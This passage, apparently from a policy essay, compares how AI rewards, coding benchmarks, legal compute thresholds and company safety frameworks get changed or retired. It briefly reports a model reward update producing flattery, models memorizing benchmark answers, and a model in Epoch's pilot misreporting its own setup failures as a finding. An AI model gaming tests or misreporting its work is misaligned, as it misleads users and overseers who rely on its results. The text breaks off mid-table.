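It is not clear that any developer has adopted Reward Reports. Gilbert and colleagues invite contributions to a public repository of reports, but their main example covers BlenderBot 3, a chatbot built by Meta, where none of the named authors worked. That example shows that outsiders can fill in a report, not that a company uses one to make decisions. OpenAI's accounts of the flattering update and the goblins contain some of what a Reward Report would, including which signals the company added and which tests it lacked. But OpenAI published them after things had gone wrong, and they don't mention Reward Reports.

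### Easier to change than LOS, but harder to predict

The AI sources don't discuss LOS, so comparing these cases with traffic grades is an inference. The clearest difference is that OpenAI controlled the reward, the model and the service, so it could withdraw a bad update in about a day, while California needed nearly seven years to get from a new law to a mandatory new metric. A company can retrain a model without its users' consent and without first persuading hundreds of cities.

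The effects of a new reward are much harder to predict than those of a new traffic threshold. If a state moved the line between grades D and E from 55 seconds of delay to 60, an engineer could use existing traffic counts to list every junction whose grade would change. Nobody can list in advance how a new reward signal will change a model's behavior. OpenAI's changes had each looked fine separately, but together they produced a model that flattered users, and a reward meant for one personality altered the others. To see the effects, the company had to train the model and then watch how it behaved with real users.

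Because one company owns the model, the people who depend on it also have little say in when it is retired. Users of dollar LIBOR had more than two years' notice before the main rates ended. ChatGPT's users had 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's final removal, although a first attempt to remove it six months earlier had given them some warning. *The GPT-4o Shock* recommends clear schedules and a short period in which both the old and new models are available.

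Some users want to take that control away from OpenAI. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that in October 2026 a #Keep4o supporter asked the company to release GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with enough computing power could then run the model, much as anyone can calculate an LOS grade. OpenAI could still revise its rewards for future models, but it could no longer withdraw the behavior that the old rewards had produced.

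## How are AI benchmarks retired and replaced?

AI companies usually publish benchmark scores to support the claim that a new model is better. A company can drop a benchmark even more easily than it can change a reward, by leaving the score out of its next announcement. But researchers, rivals and customers may keep using the benchmark.

Researchers are often the first to depend on a benchmark. The easiest way to show that a new method beats an old one is to run both on the same test, and each paper that does this gives the next one more results to compare with. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch et al., 2021) examined which datasets machine-learning papers used between 2015 and 2020. Research on a given task increasingly relied on a few datasets, and datasets created by just 12 institutions accounted for more than half of the recorded uses. This looks like Arthur's model of lock-in, in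 which each earlier user makes a method more attractive. But some concentration is useful, because researchers who all use different tests can't compare their results.

Companies then advertise the scores, and customers use them to choose products. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) describes how scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, spread from launch posts to sales decks and executive briefings. It also cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs, who had come to use outside benchmark scores routinely when choosing a model.

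### How a test runs out of room

A benchmark is saturated when leading systems score so high that it no longer separates them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a model released in September 2026, reports 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the security test ExploitBench. A better model could raise these scores by at most two percentage points.

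Scores become hard to compare well before that. If a test's 500 problems are a random sample of similar problems, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, so a lead of half a point means little. Faulty problems also lower the highest score a model can legitimately reach. A developer who sees progress slowing may not know whether the models have stopped improving or the remaining problems can't be solved.

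OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score on the benchmark rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

### What was wrong with SWE-bench Verified?

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts with a real bug report or request that the project's developers have already resolved. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the developers' fix, and has to write its own. The model's fix must then pass two sets of hidden tests. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed, and the second checks that everything else still works.

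Many of the problems in the original SWE-bench were vague or had unfair tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The new version had real tasks, human checks and automatic grading, which probably helped it become a standard. The blogger Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, called SWE-bench one of the benchmarks that AI labs "love to list".

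For its 2026 audit, OpenAI picked the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

| What the engineers found | Share of the 138 problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for something the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other serious flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
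| No serious flaw | 40.6% | 56 |

In one problem, the tests called a function named `get_annotation`, but that name wasn't in the description, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another, the developers' original change had fixed three bugs, but the description mentioned only one, so models often fixed that bug and failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI audited problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% found to have flaws is not a rate for the whole benchmark. Those 82 problems are about 16% of the 500, more than the 5% to 10% that *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide to the test by the research group Epoch AI, gives as its earlier estimate. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 would score about 84%, so the best score of 80.9% left little room for improvement.

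A model could score higher by guessing or remembering details missing from a problem's description. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One problem's tests required a new setting that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned of the setting from the software's later release notes.

To test whether models had memorized the benchmark's problems, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so in one case from the problem's ID alone. GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks. The results are good evidence that the models had seen some of the problems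 in training, but they don't measure how many points this added to any model's score.

Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that examined two older coding tests and found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' results on the problems most and least similar to their training data. Memorization may not explain the whole gap, because problems that resemble a lot of existing code may also be easier.

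### Who stopped using it?

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorization. Anthropic still reported a SWE-bench Verified score for Claude Opus 4.7 and noted in a footnote that its checks had flagged some problems as possibly memorized. Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed" but still publishes results for it.

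No one can withdraw SWE-bench Verified the way regulators withdrew LIBOR, because its problems are public and anyone can test a model on them. In this way it is more like an LOS grade, though this comparison is an inference. But no law or fee seems to depend on the benchmark, so a company that wants to stop using it only has to persuade its readers to accept a different number.

Finding a good replacement was harder. In July 2026, less than five months after recommending SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. It retracted the recommendation. According to Ganhotra, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, the leading model must have passed some of the broken ones, perhaps because it remembered the answers,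 guessed well or faced tests that were too lenient.

OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task in either audit, so other developers can't remove the bad tasks and recalculate old scores. That would have been the easiest way to keep the two benchmarks useful. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish an "audit trail", including what reviewers removed, how the organizers limited leaks, and a second score on any cleaner part of the test.

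By September 2026 some companies had switched to other tests. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the launch announcement for a coding model, compares models on FrontierCode, DeepSWE and two versions of Terminal-Bench, but not on SWE-bench Verified or SWE-bench Pro.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, created the FrontierCode benchmark. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that models can already write correct code, so a benchmark should measure whether the code is good. Their standard is whether a project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, would merge it. More than 20 maintainers built the tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task.

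A model's change has to pass hidden tests, as in SWE-bench. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, graders also apply the maintainer's written criteria, which cover things such as style and whether the change follows the project's conventions. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) explains that each criterion has a weight, and that a change gets zero if it fails any "blocking" criterion. For example, a change that meets criteria worth 90 points out of 100 still gets zero if it leaves a security hole that the maintainer would never accept.

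Version 2.0, released in October 2026, draws on 55% more projects than before and has 43% more blocking criteria. Its model solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those of version 1.1. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the instructions mention a bug in one place and the same bug exists in neighboring code, the model should find and fix both.

OpenAI had counted a very similar feature as a flaw in SWE-bench Verified, where the tests checked for fixes that the description left out. The difference is whether a good engineer could have inferred the requirement from the instructions and the code. Nobody could guess the name `get_annotation`, but a careful engineer would look for other copies of a bug. Many cases will fall between these two, and the maintainer has to decide those cases. FrontierCode therefore probably comes closer to what customers want,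 but depends more on the judgment of a small group of people.

### Who builds the replacements?

Cognition has several interests in the results of its benchmark, FrontierCode. It sells coding tools and advertised SWE-2 with a FrontierCode score of 50.0%, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at a much lower cost. It also works with companies whose models it ranks, and one of its executives endorsed GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's launch post. Outsiders can't easily check the results, and Epoch AI rates version 1.1 of the benchmark "Not enough info".

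Some evidence, however, suggests that Cognition was not only trying to flatter its own product. Less than seven weeks after launching SWE-2, it published FrontierCode 2.0, on which SWE-2 scored only 23.9% and fell from third to sixth of the eight models compared. In November, Anthropic reported a FrontierCode 2.0 score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, so at least one large lab found the test worth using.

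Other companies have tests that outsiders can't examine. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 included a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", with no results for rival models and no description of the tasks. The coding company Cursor promoted its Composer 2.5 model with its own benchmark. Secrecy has an advantage, since a model can't memorize unpublished problems, and OpenAI has called for more privately written tests for this reason. But readers have to trust the company that benefits from the score.

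An independent auditor could see the tasks without publishing them. Epoch AI began reviewing other groups' benchmarks in October 2026 (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Two weeks later, it reported on eight more (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). One passed, three were flawed, and Epoch couldn't judge the other four because too little about them had been published. Epoch also builds benchmarks, so it is not a complete outsider, but it doesn't sell the models it ranks.

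### Connecting an old test to a new one

When a new benchmark replaces an old one, a reader needs some way to tell whether 45% on the new test is better than 55% on the old. The simplest way is to give both tests to the same models, as Cognition did. Five of its eight models show the pattern:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
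| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The new test is harder for every model, and much harder for the weaker ones. Old scores therefore can't be converted to new ones by subtracting a fixed number of points, whereas lenders could move from LIBOR to SOFR by adding a fixed amount.

The models also have to be tested under the same conditions on both benchmarks. A model works on a coding task through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, instructions and a budget. Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold and testing setup for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and scores rose significantly although the problems stayed the same. Developers have also left out different problems. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*,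 Marie (2026) complains that companies now publish coding scores with very little detail about the setup. Taken at face value, the September 2026 scores made Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 look better at coding than GPT-6.

### Epoch's model of ability and difficulty

Epoch AI connects many benchmarks at once in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It gives each model an ability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *s*, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is a logistic curve:

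score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch fits *C*, *D* and *s* to all the published scores together. No model has to take every test, as long as enough models have taken more than one.

Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 0 and both tests have a slope of 1. Only model B has taken both.

| Invented example | Ability | Old test | New test (difficulty 2.2) |
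|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, now retired | 0 | 50% | 10% (estimated) |
| Model B | 2.2 | 90% | 50% |
| Model C, the newest | 3.2 | 96% (estimated) | 73% |

Model B's 90% on the old test gives it an ability of 2.2, because 1 / (1 + *e*^(−2.2)) is about 0.9. It scored 50% on the new test, so the new test's difficulty must also be 2.2. Model C scored 73% on the new test, which puts its ability one unit higher, at 3.2. By these estimates, A and C are far apart, although they never took the same test. The old test had stopped being useful because it would separate B from C by only six points.

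The method assumes that the scores reflect the models' real abilities. If model B had memorized some answers and would otherwise have scored 80% on the old test, its ability would be only 1.4. The new test's difficulty would then also be 1.4, and the ability of model C, the newest model, would be 2.4. Model B's contaminated score would therefore have inflated the estimates for both models.

It also assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability on every test. The FrontierCode scores allow a rough check of that assumption. If the curve has to fit Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 on both versions, the slope for version 2.0 must be about three times the slope for version 1.1. SWE-2 should then score about 31% on version 2.0, but it scored 23.9%. Cognition's training may have helped with version 1.1 more than with coding in general, which is a risk for any company that develops a model and a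 benchmark together. SWE-2 may instead be weak at the thoroughness that version 2.0 emphasizes. The training still helped, since SWE-2 scores about six points higher on both versions than Kimi K3, the model Cognition built it from.

Epoch's figures show a similar problem across subjects. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering tests alone, Fable leads 167 to 164. The estimates can also change without any change to the models. By late October, Mantell and Stewart gave Fable 5.1 an overall score of 166, presumably because new results had changed the fit.

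### What the index missed at Epoch's own office

Epoch has also tested models on work that its staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the models' output against the requirements that a human employee would have to meet, so a score of 100% means Epoch could hand over the task. In October 2026, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%.

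A model that scores 65% may save less than 65% of the work, because the requirements it missed may be the hardest ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't produce an answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An employee who had to find that mistake might not save much time.

In the next round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index. Epoch's formula predicts that models with equal ability will get the same score on any test, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 points less than Fable 5.2. Neither model met the employee standard on any task.

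The gap is good evidence that models with equal index scores can differ greatly in usefulness, but weaker evidence about which model is better in general. The October round had only 11 tasks, all from one small research organization with its own taste in charts and prose. Most benchmarks in an index have answers that a computer can check, while much of Epoch's work requires judgment, where Hong and colleagues found the models weakest.

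People have to grade this kind of work, which makes it expensive. Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better work by humans, so using them as graders would have hidden some of the failures. The test also changes as models improve. Epoch removed a simple chart task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and now partly automates that step. If a model would have scored 100% on a removed task and averages 65% on the other 11, removing the task lowers its average by about three points, even though the model is no worse.

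Another test of professional work put the two models in a different order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. Their benchmark, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields that they consider most valuable for advanced models, including chip design, law and trading. A law firm and a small research group could therefore have good reason to buy different models.

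## What happens when an AI metric is written into law?

Once a metric is written into law, only someone with legal authority can change it, whereas a company can stop reporting a benchmark whenever it likes. The best-known legal metric in AI is a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In the European Union, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations has extra duties to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from hackers. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26.

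### Why legislators chose to count computation

Legislators who want to regulate the most powerful models need a way to exempt the rest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple rule that compares one quantity with one value to decide who gets more scrutiny. Nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists, though that would be the obvious quantity to use.

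Developers know in advance roughly how much computation they will use, because they have to reserve the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that a government can therefore call for an audit before training starts. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate their total before the main training run, and they must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold.

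The Commission also considered it infeasible to list the exact capabilities that make a model general-purpose. Its guidelines call training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but one that combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in a single number. The number is also hard to dispute if both inputs are known. An AI developer chooses both, whereas an engineer forecasting delay at a junction has to predict what thousands of drivers will do.

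### How to estimate training compute

For a typical large language model, the guidelines give this approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and training needs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Here is the calculation for two models:

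| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Calculation | 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) |
| Training compute | 6.3 × 10^24 | about 3.8 × 10^25 |
| EU line (10^25) | Below | Above |
| California and New York line (10^26) | Below | Below |

Developers can instead multiply the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the average share of that speed they reach. In one of the guidelines' examples, a chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second and runs at half that speed on average. Ten thousand such chips would reach the EU threshold in about 23 days.

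The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, which is above it.

A sharp threshold also gives AI developers a reason to stop just short of it. A model with 100 billion parameters crosses the EU threshold if it trains on 17 trillion tokens, but not if it trains on 16.5 trillion. Leaving out 3% of the data would probably make little difference to what the model can do. A builder who drops a few homes to keep a junction at level of service D is doing much the same thing, though this comparison is an inference.

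### Learning from another model's output

Developers often train a model on synthetic data, which is text that another model wrote. Under the guidelines, the computation used to generate private synthetic data counts toward the new model's total, even if the developer later threw the text away. If the text is public, the computation doesn't count, because a developer may be unable to tell it from other text on the internet.

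Suppose a developer uses the larger model in the table to generate 5 trillion of the smaller model's 15 trillion training tokens. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, so this adds 2 × 405 billion × 5 trillion, or about 4.1 × 10^24, operations. The smaller model's total rises from 6.3 × 10^24 to about 1.04 × 10^25, just over the EU threshold. If the developer publishes the generated text, the total falls back to 6.3 × 10^24, although the model is the same.

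The developer doesn't have to count the 3.8 × 10^25 operations used to train the larger model in either case. The smaller model may have learned a great deal from the larger one, so its operation count can understate its abilities.

### Who can change the number?

The EU, California and New York all provide for reviewing the threshold, as did a 2023 US executive order, but they gave different people the power to change it.

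| Law | Line | Who can change it | Has anyone changed it by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the member states' Council objects | No |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | No, and the first advice is due in January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state office from 2028 | No, though legislators dropped a cost test that went with it |
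| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | The Secretary of Commerce | No, and the president revoked the order in January 2025 |

The EU has the quickest procedure. *Article 51* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission does this by delegated act, without a new law. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats this as an example of how regulators could revise such limits quickly.

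The Commission has not used the power so far. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that in July 2025 the Commission planned to brief member states on updating the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Nine months later the Commission still had not committed to one, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

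EU legislators had another chance to change the threshold when they amended the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated July 8. The official text of July 27, which includes those amendments, still sets the threshold at 10^25, and it seems not to have changed since.

The Commission was much quicker to change a different number. Its draft guidelines suggested 10^22 operations as a sign that a model is "general-purpose", which brings lighter duties. *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, compares the draft with the final version, which raised the figure to 10^23. The Commission explained that several of the small models behind its first figure came from academics and nonprofits, which it did not mean to regulate. It made the change within three months of opening the consultation. But the figure was only a draft in non-binding guidance,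 so few people could have come to depend on it.

### California and New York keep the decision

Under California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but only the legislature can change them. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited comments until June 1, 2026. The first recommendations are due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

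An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition, but legislators replaced this with yearly recommendations, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. In 2024 the same committee proposed letting a new state division update which models SB 1047 covered, but the governor vetoed that bill. The legislature had been more willing to delegate in SB 743, which let a state office choose the replacement for LOS.

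The review criteria in SB 53 may also favor keeping the existing threshold of 10^26. The department has to consider thresholds in other laws and whether developers can tell before training that they are covered. It should also prefer a definition that is simple to apply and that outsiders can check. Training compute does well on the first three criteria, and a test of the finished model would do badly on at least two of those three. If other governments also look for a number to match, 10^26 could last because it is widely used. This is an inference from the criteria, since the department has not yet completed a review.

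New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text in *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) creates an office that will recommend updates each year starting in 2028. The office can write rules to carry out the act, but the text does not expressly allow it to change the threshold.

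The original RAISE Act applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computation, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amendments matched the definition to California's. New York could change its tests easily because no company had yet had to comply with them.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second with fast enough networking, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A cluster running at 10^20 operations a second would take less than 12 days to train a model at the reporting threshold. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in 2025, but the 10^26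 threshold appeared again later that year in the California and New York laws.

Reviews do sometimes lead to changes. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes Canada's directive on automated decisions by government departments, which took effect in 2019. After three rounds of review, the government had amended it twice by 2023. But the directive covers the government's own software, so officials could change it without passing a law or imposing new costs on private companies.

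### Should the line go up or down?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the computation used for the largest models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the largest model uses 64 times as much computation as the largest model of three years earlier. The EU's computation threshold dates from 2023, and in April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably cross it in the coming months, although the duties it triggers are meant for the most advanced models.

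Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computation. If the amount needed halves each year, then after three years a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations using only 1.25 × 10^24, well below the EU threshold.

A government that wants to regulate only the leading developers should therefore raise the threshold as the largest models grow. One that wants to cover every model able to help someone make a biological weapon may need to lower it as methods improve, because that ability remains dangerous even after a better model comes out.

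The EU leans toward the first goal. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. But the number used to approximate this standard is fixed, so it should become less accurate over time unless the Commission raises it.

California's review also aims to keep the definition limited to models at the frontier. But in SB 53, legislators acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that the state might then need another law. Raising the threshold would leave more of these models outside the current law.

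The EU has a partial remedy for a threshold that is set too low. A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to show that the model does not match the most advanced ones, for example with benchmark results. The developer has to supply the evidence and meet its duties while the Commission decides. It can't succeed by promising good safeguards, because a model with safeguards can still pose the risk they address.

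This procedure lets the Commission correct mistakes without changing the threshold for everyone. But if 40 companies each have to argue that the threshold is out of date, raising it would take less work. Frequent changes also cause problems, since a developer who starts planning a model under one threshold may finish it under another. A slow revision by itself is therefore weak evidence of lock-in. Stronger evidence would be the Commission deciding that the threshold was wrong but keeping it because too many companies and rules depended on it.

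### Computation after training

A model can also become more capable after training if it spends longer on each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing compute threshold counts the computation used in training, and none imposes a duty based on inference, the computation a model does when it is used.

The computation a model uses to produce answers doesn't count toward the threshold, even though it can exceed the computation used in training. The 70-billion-parameter model in the table needs about 1.4 × 10^11 operations to produce one token. An answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes 1.4 × 10^16 operations, a hundred times as many as one with 1,000 tokens. A billion of the longer answers would take 1.4 × 10^25 operations, more than twice what it took to train the model.

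*Beyond Training* cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identify four ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, enlarge a trained model, or use unusually large amounts of computation at inference. The laws already cover some of these methods, and the clearest gap is inference. California and New York count later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, and the EU's guidelines count the computation behind any reused parts.

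These rules also rely on developers' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that, as of April 2026, neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical way to check whether a developer had reported a training run accurately or at all. Shen and colleagues argue that a requirement nobody can check will not protect anyone effectively. That slightly overstates the problem, because fines and the risk of a whistleblower give companies some reason to be honest. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

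Despite these problems, *Beyond Training* supports keeping training thresholds as a first screen for models that may need attention. The European Commission may also put a model below the threshold in the same category as those above it if its abilities or effects are equivalent. The Commission notes in its FAQ that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A small model that reasons for a long time could be covered this way, but someone would have to notice it first.

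### Testing abilities, or counting money

Capability tests measure something closer to what legislators care about. A government could require safeguards for any model that gives useful help with a cyberattack, however little computation went into training it. The EU already has the power to add benchmarks to its definition, and the Commission may eventually use them to identify general-purpose models too.

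But a government can't test a model before it exists, so relying on tests instead of compute would lose the early warning that compute gives. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also argues against tests as the main trigger because they can't cover every risk. In 2025 the Commission expected outside evaluators to use inconsistent methods at first. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's own evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. That is a small team to test tens of models in depth and retest each one after major changes.

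Using both compute and tests avoids some of these problems, and the EU already does so. A compute threshold determines which developers must run tests, and the tests help show what precautions a model needs. An error in the threshold can make a developer run unnecessary tests or let a dangerous model go untested. Missing a dangerous model is much worse, which is an argument for keeping the threshold fairly low.

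Another option is to base the threshold on the cost of training. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a threshold of $100 million, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. If better chips halve the price of computation, a developer can use twice as many operations before reaching the threshold, without any change to the law. But two companies can pay different prices for the same chips. Cost also depends more on accounting choices than a count of operations does, because a company that owns its data centers has to decide how much of their cost to assign to each model.

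Governments could also regulate companies instead of models. California and New York partly do this by reserving their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York originally defined large developers by compute, then switched to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

For example, a start-up with revenue of $50 million might train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. In California, it would have to publish basic information about the model and report serious safety incidents, but not publish a safety framework. A large company with an identical model would have to do all three. A revenue test is easy to check and protects small businesses, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up can also raise billions before it earns much, and investment doesn't count as revenue.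 Both states keep the compute threshold, so the revenue test adds a second condition without fixing the first.

### Technical standards as a second route to lock-in

A measure can also become entrenched through the technical documents people use to show they have obeyed a law. No federal rule ever required American road engineers to reach a certain LOS grade, but many followed a design guide that recommended one. The EU's AI Act could give technical standards a similar role, although this comparison is an inference.

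The act sets broad requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring or policing. European standards bodies are supposed to write the details in documents that the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) calls harmonised standards. Once the EU publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in its official journal, regulators presume that a system built to that standard meets the requirements the standard covers.

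A company may use a method other than the standard, but it then has to show in some other way that it meets the law. Most companies will probably prefer the standard, even if they think another method is better. Auditors could then train their staff on it, software companies could build tools for it, and customers could put it in contracts. If the standard included a poor measure of accuracy or bias, all of them would have a reason to keep using that measure. To replace it, the standards bodies would have to agree on a new version of the standard, and the EU would have to recognize that version.

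Little of this has happened yet, because the standards are late. The European Parliament briefing gives this history:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI |
| April 2025 | They miss the first deadline |
| August 2025 | They miss the extended deadline |
| July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus postpones the high-risk rules, partly because of the missing standards |
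| October 2026 | The first standard appears |

The rules for uses such as hiring and policing will now apply from December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI built into products such as medical devices will apply from August 2028, a year late. Legislators changed the dates because the law depended on documents that did not yet exist. Existing standards could cause a similar delay if a revision were late, because companies might ask regulators to keep accepting the old version.

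The October standard covers how companies manage quality, so it mainly concerns their procedures. It is less likely to lock in a particular score than a standard for measuring accuracy would be. But procedures can also become entrenched once companies have hired people to carry them out and auditors to check them.

By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It refers developers to a voluntary code of practice instead. Following the code helps a developer show compliance, but only following a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance. Developers therefore have less certainty than a standard would give them, but the EU can change how it wants models tested without waiting for a standards body.

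## How have AI companies changed their own safety thresholds?

Compute thresholds determine which developers have legal duties, but AI companies mostly decide for themselves how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. They publish these decisions in safety frameworks, which specify the safeguards required for different test results. The California and New York laws require the largest developers to publish a framework but let them set their own thresholds.

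### From a test result to a safeguard

A company tests whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. If the result crosses a threshold the company set in advance, the company must add particular safeguards before going further.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. The third level was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement of the policy's third version that it built classifiers to meet this level. These programs check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic switched on the third level's safeguards in May 2025.

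A framework also has to specify what happens if the safeguards aren't ready in time. Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment in that case, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic withdrew that commitment on February 24, 2026. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) with its replacement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), as the company and GovAI describe them.

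| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
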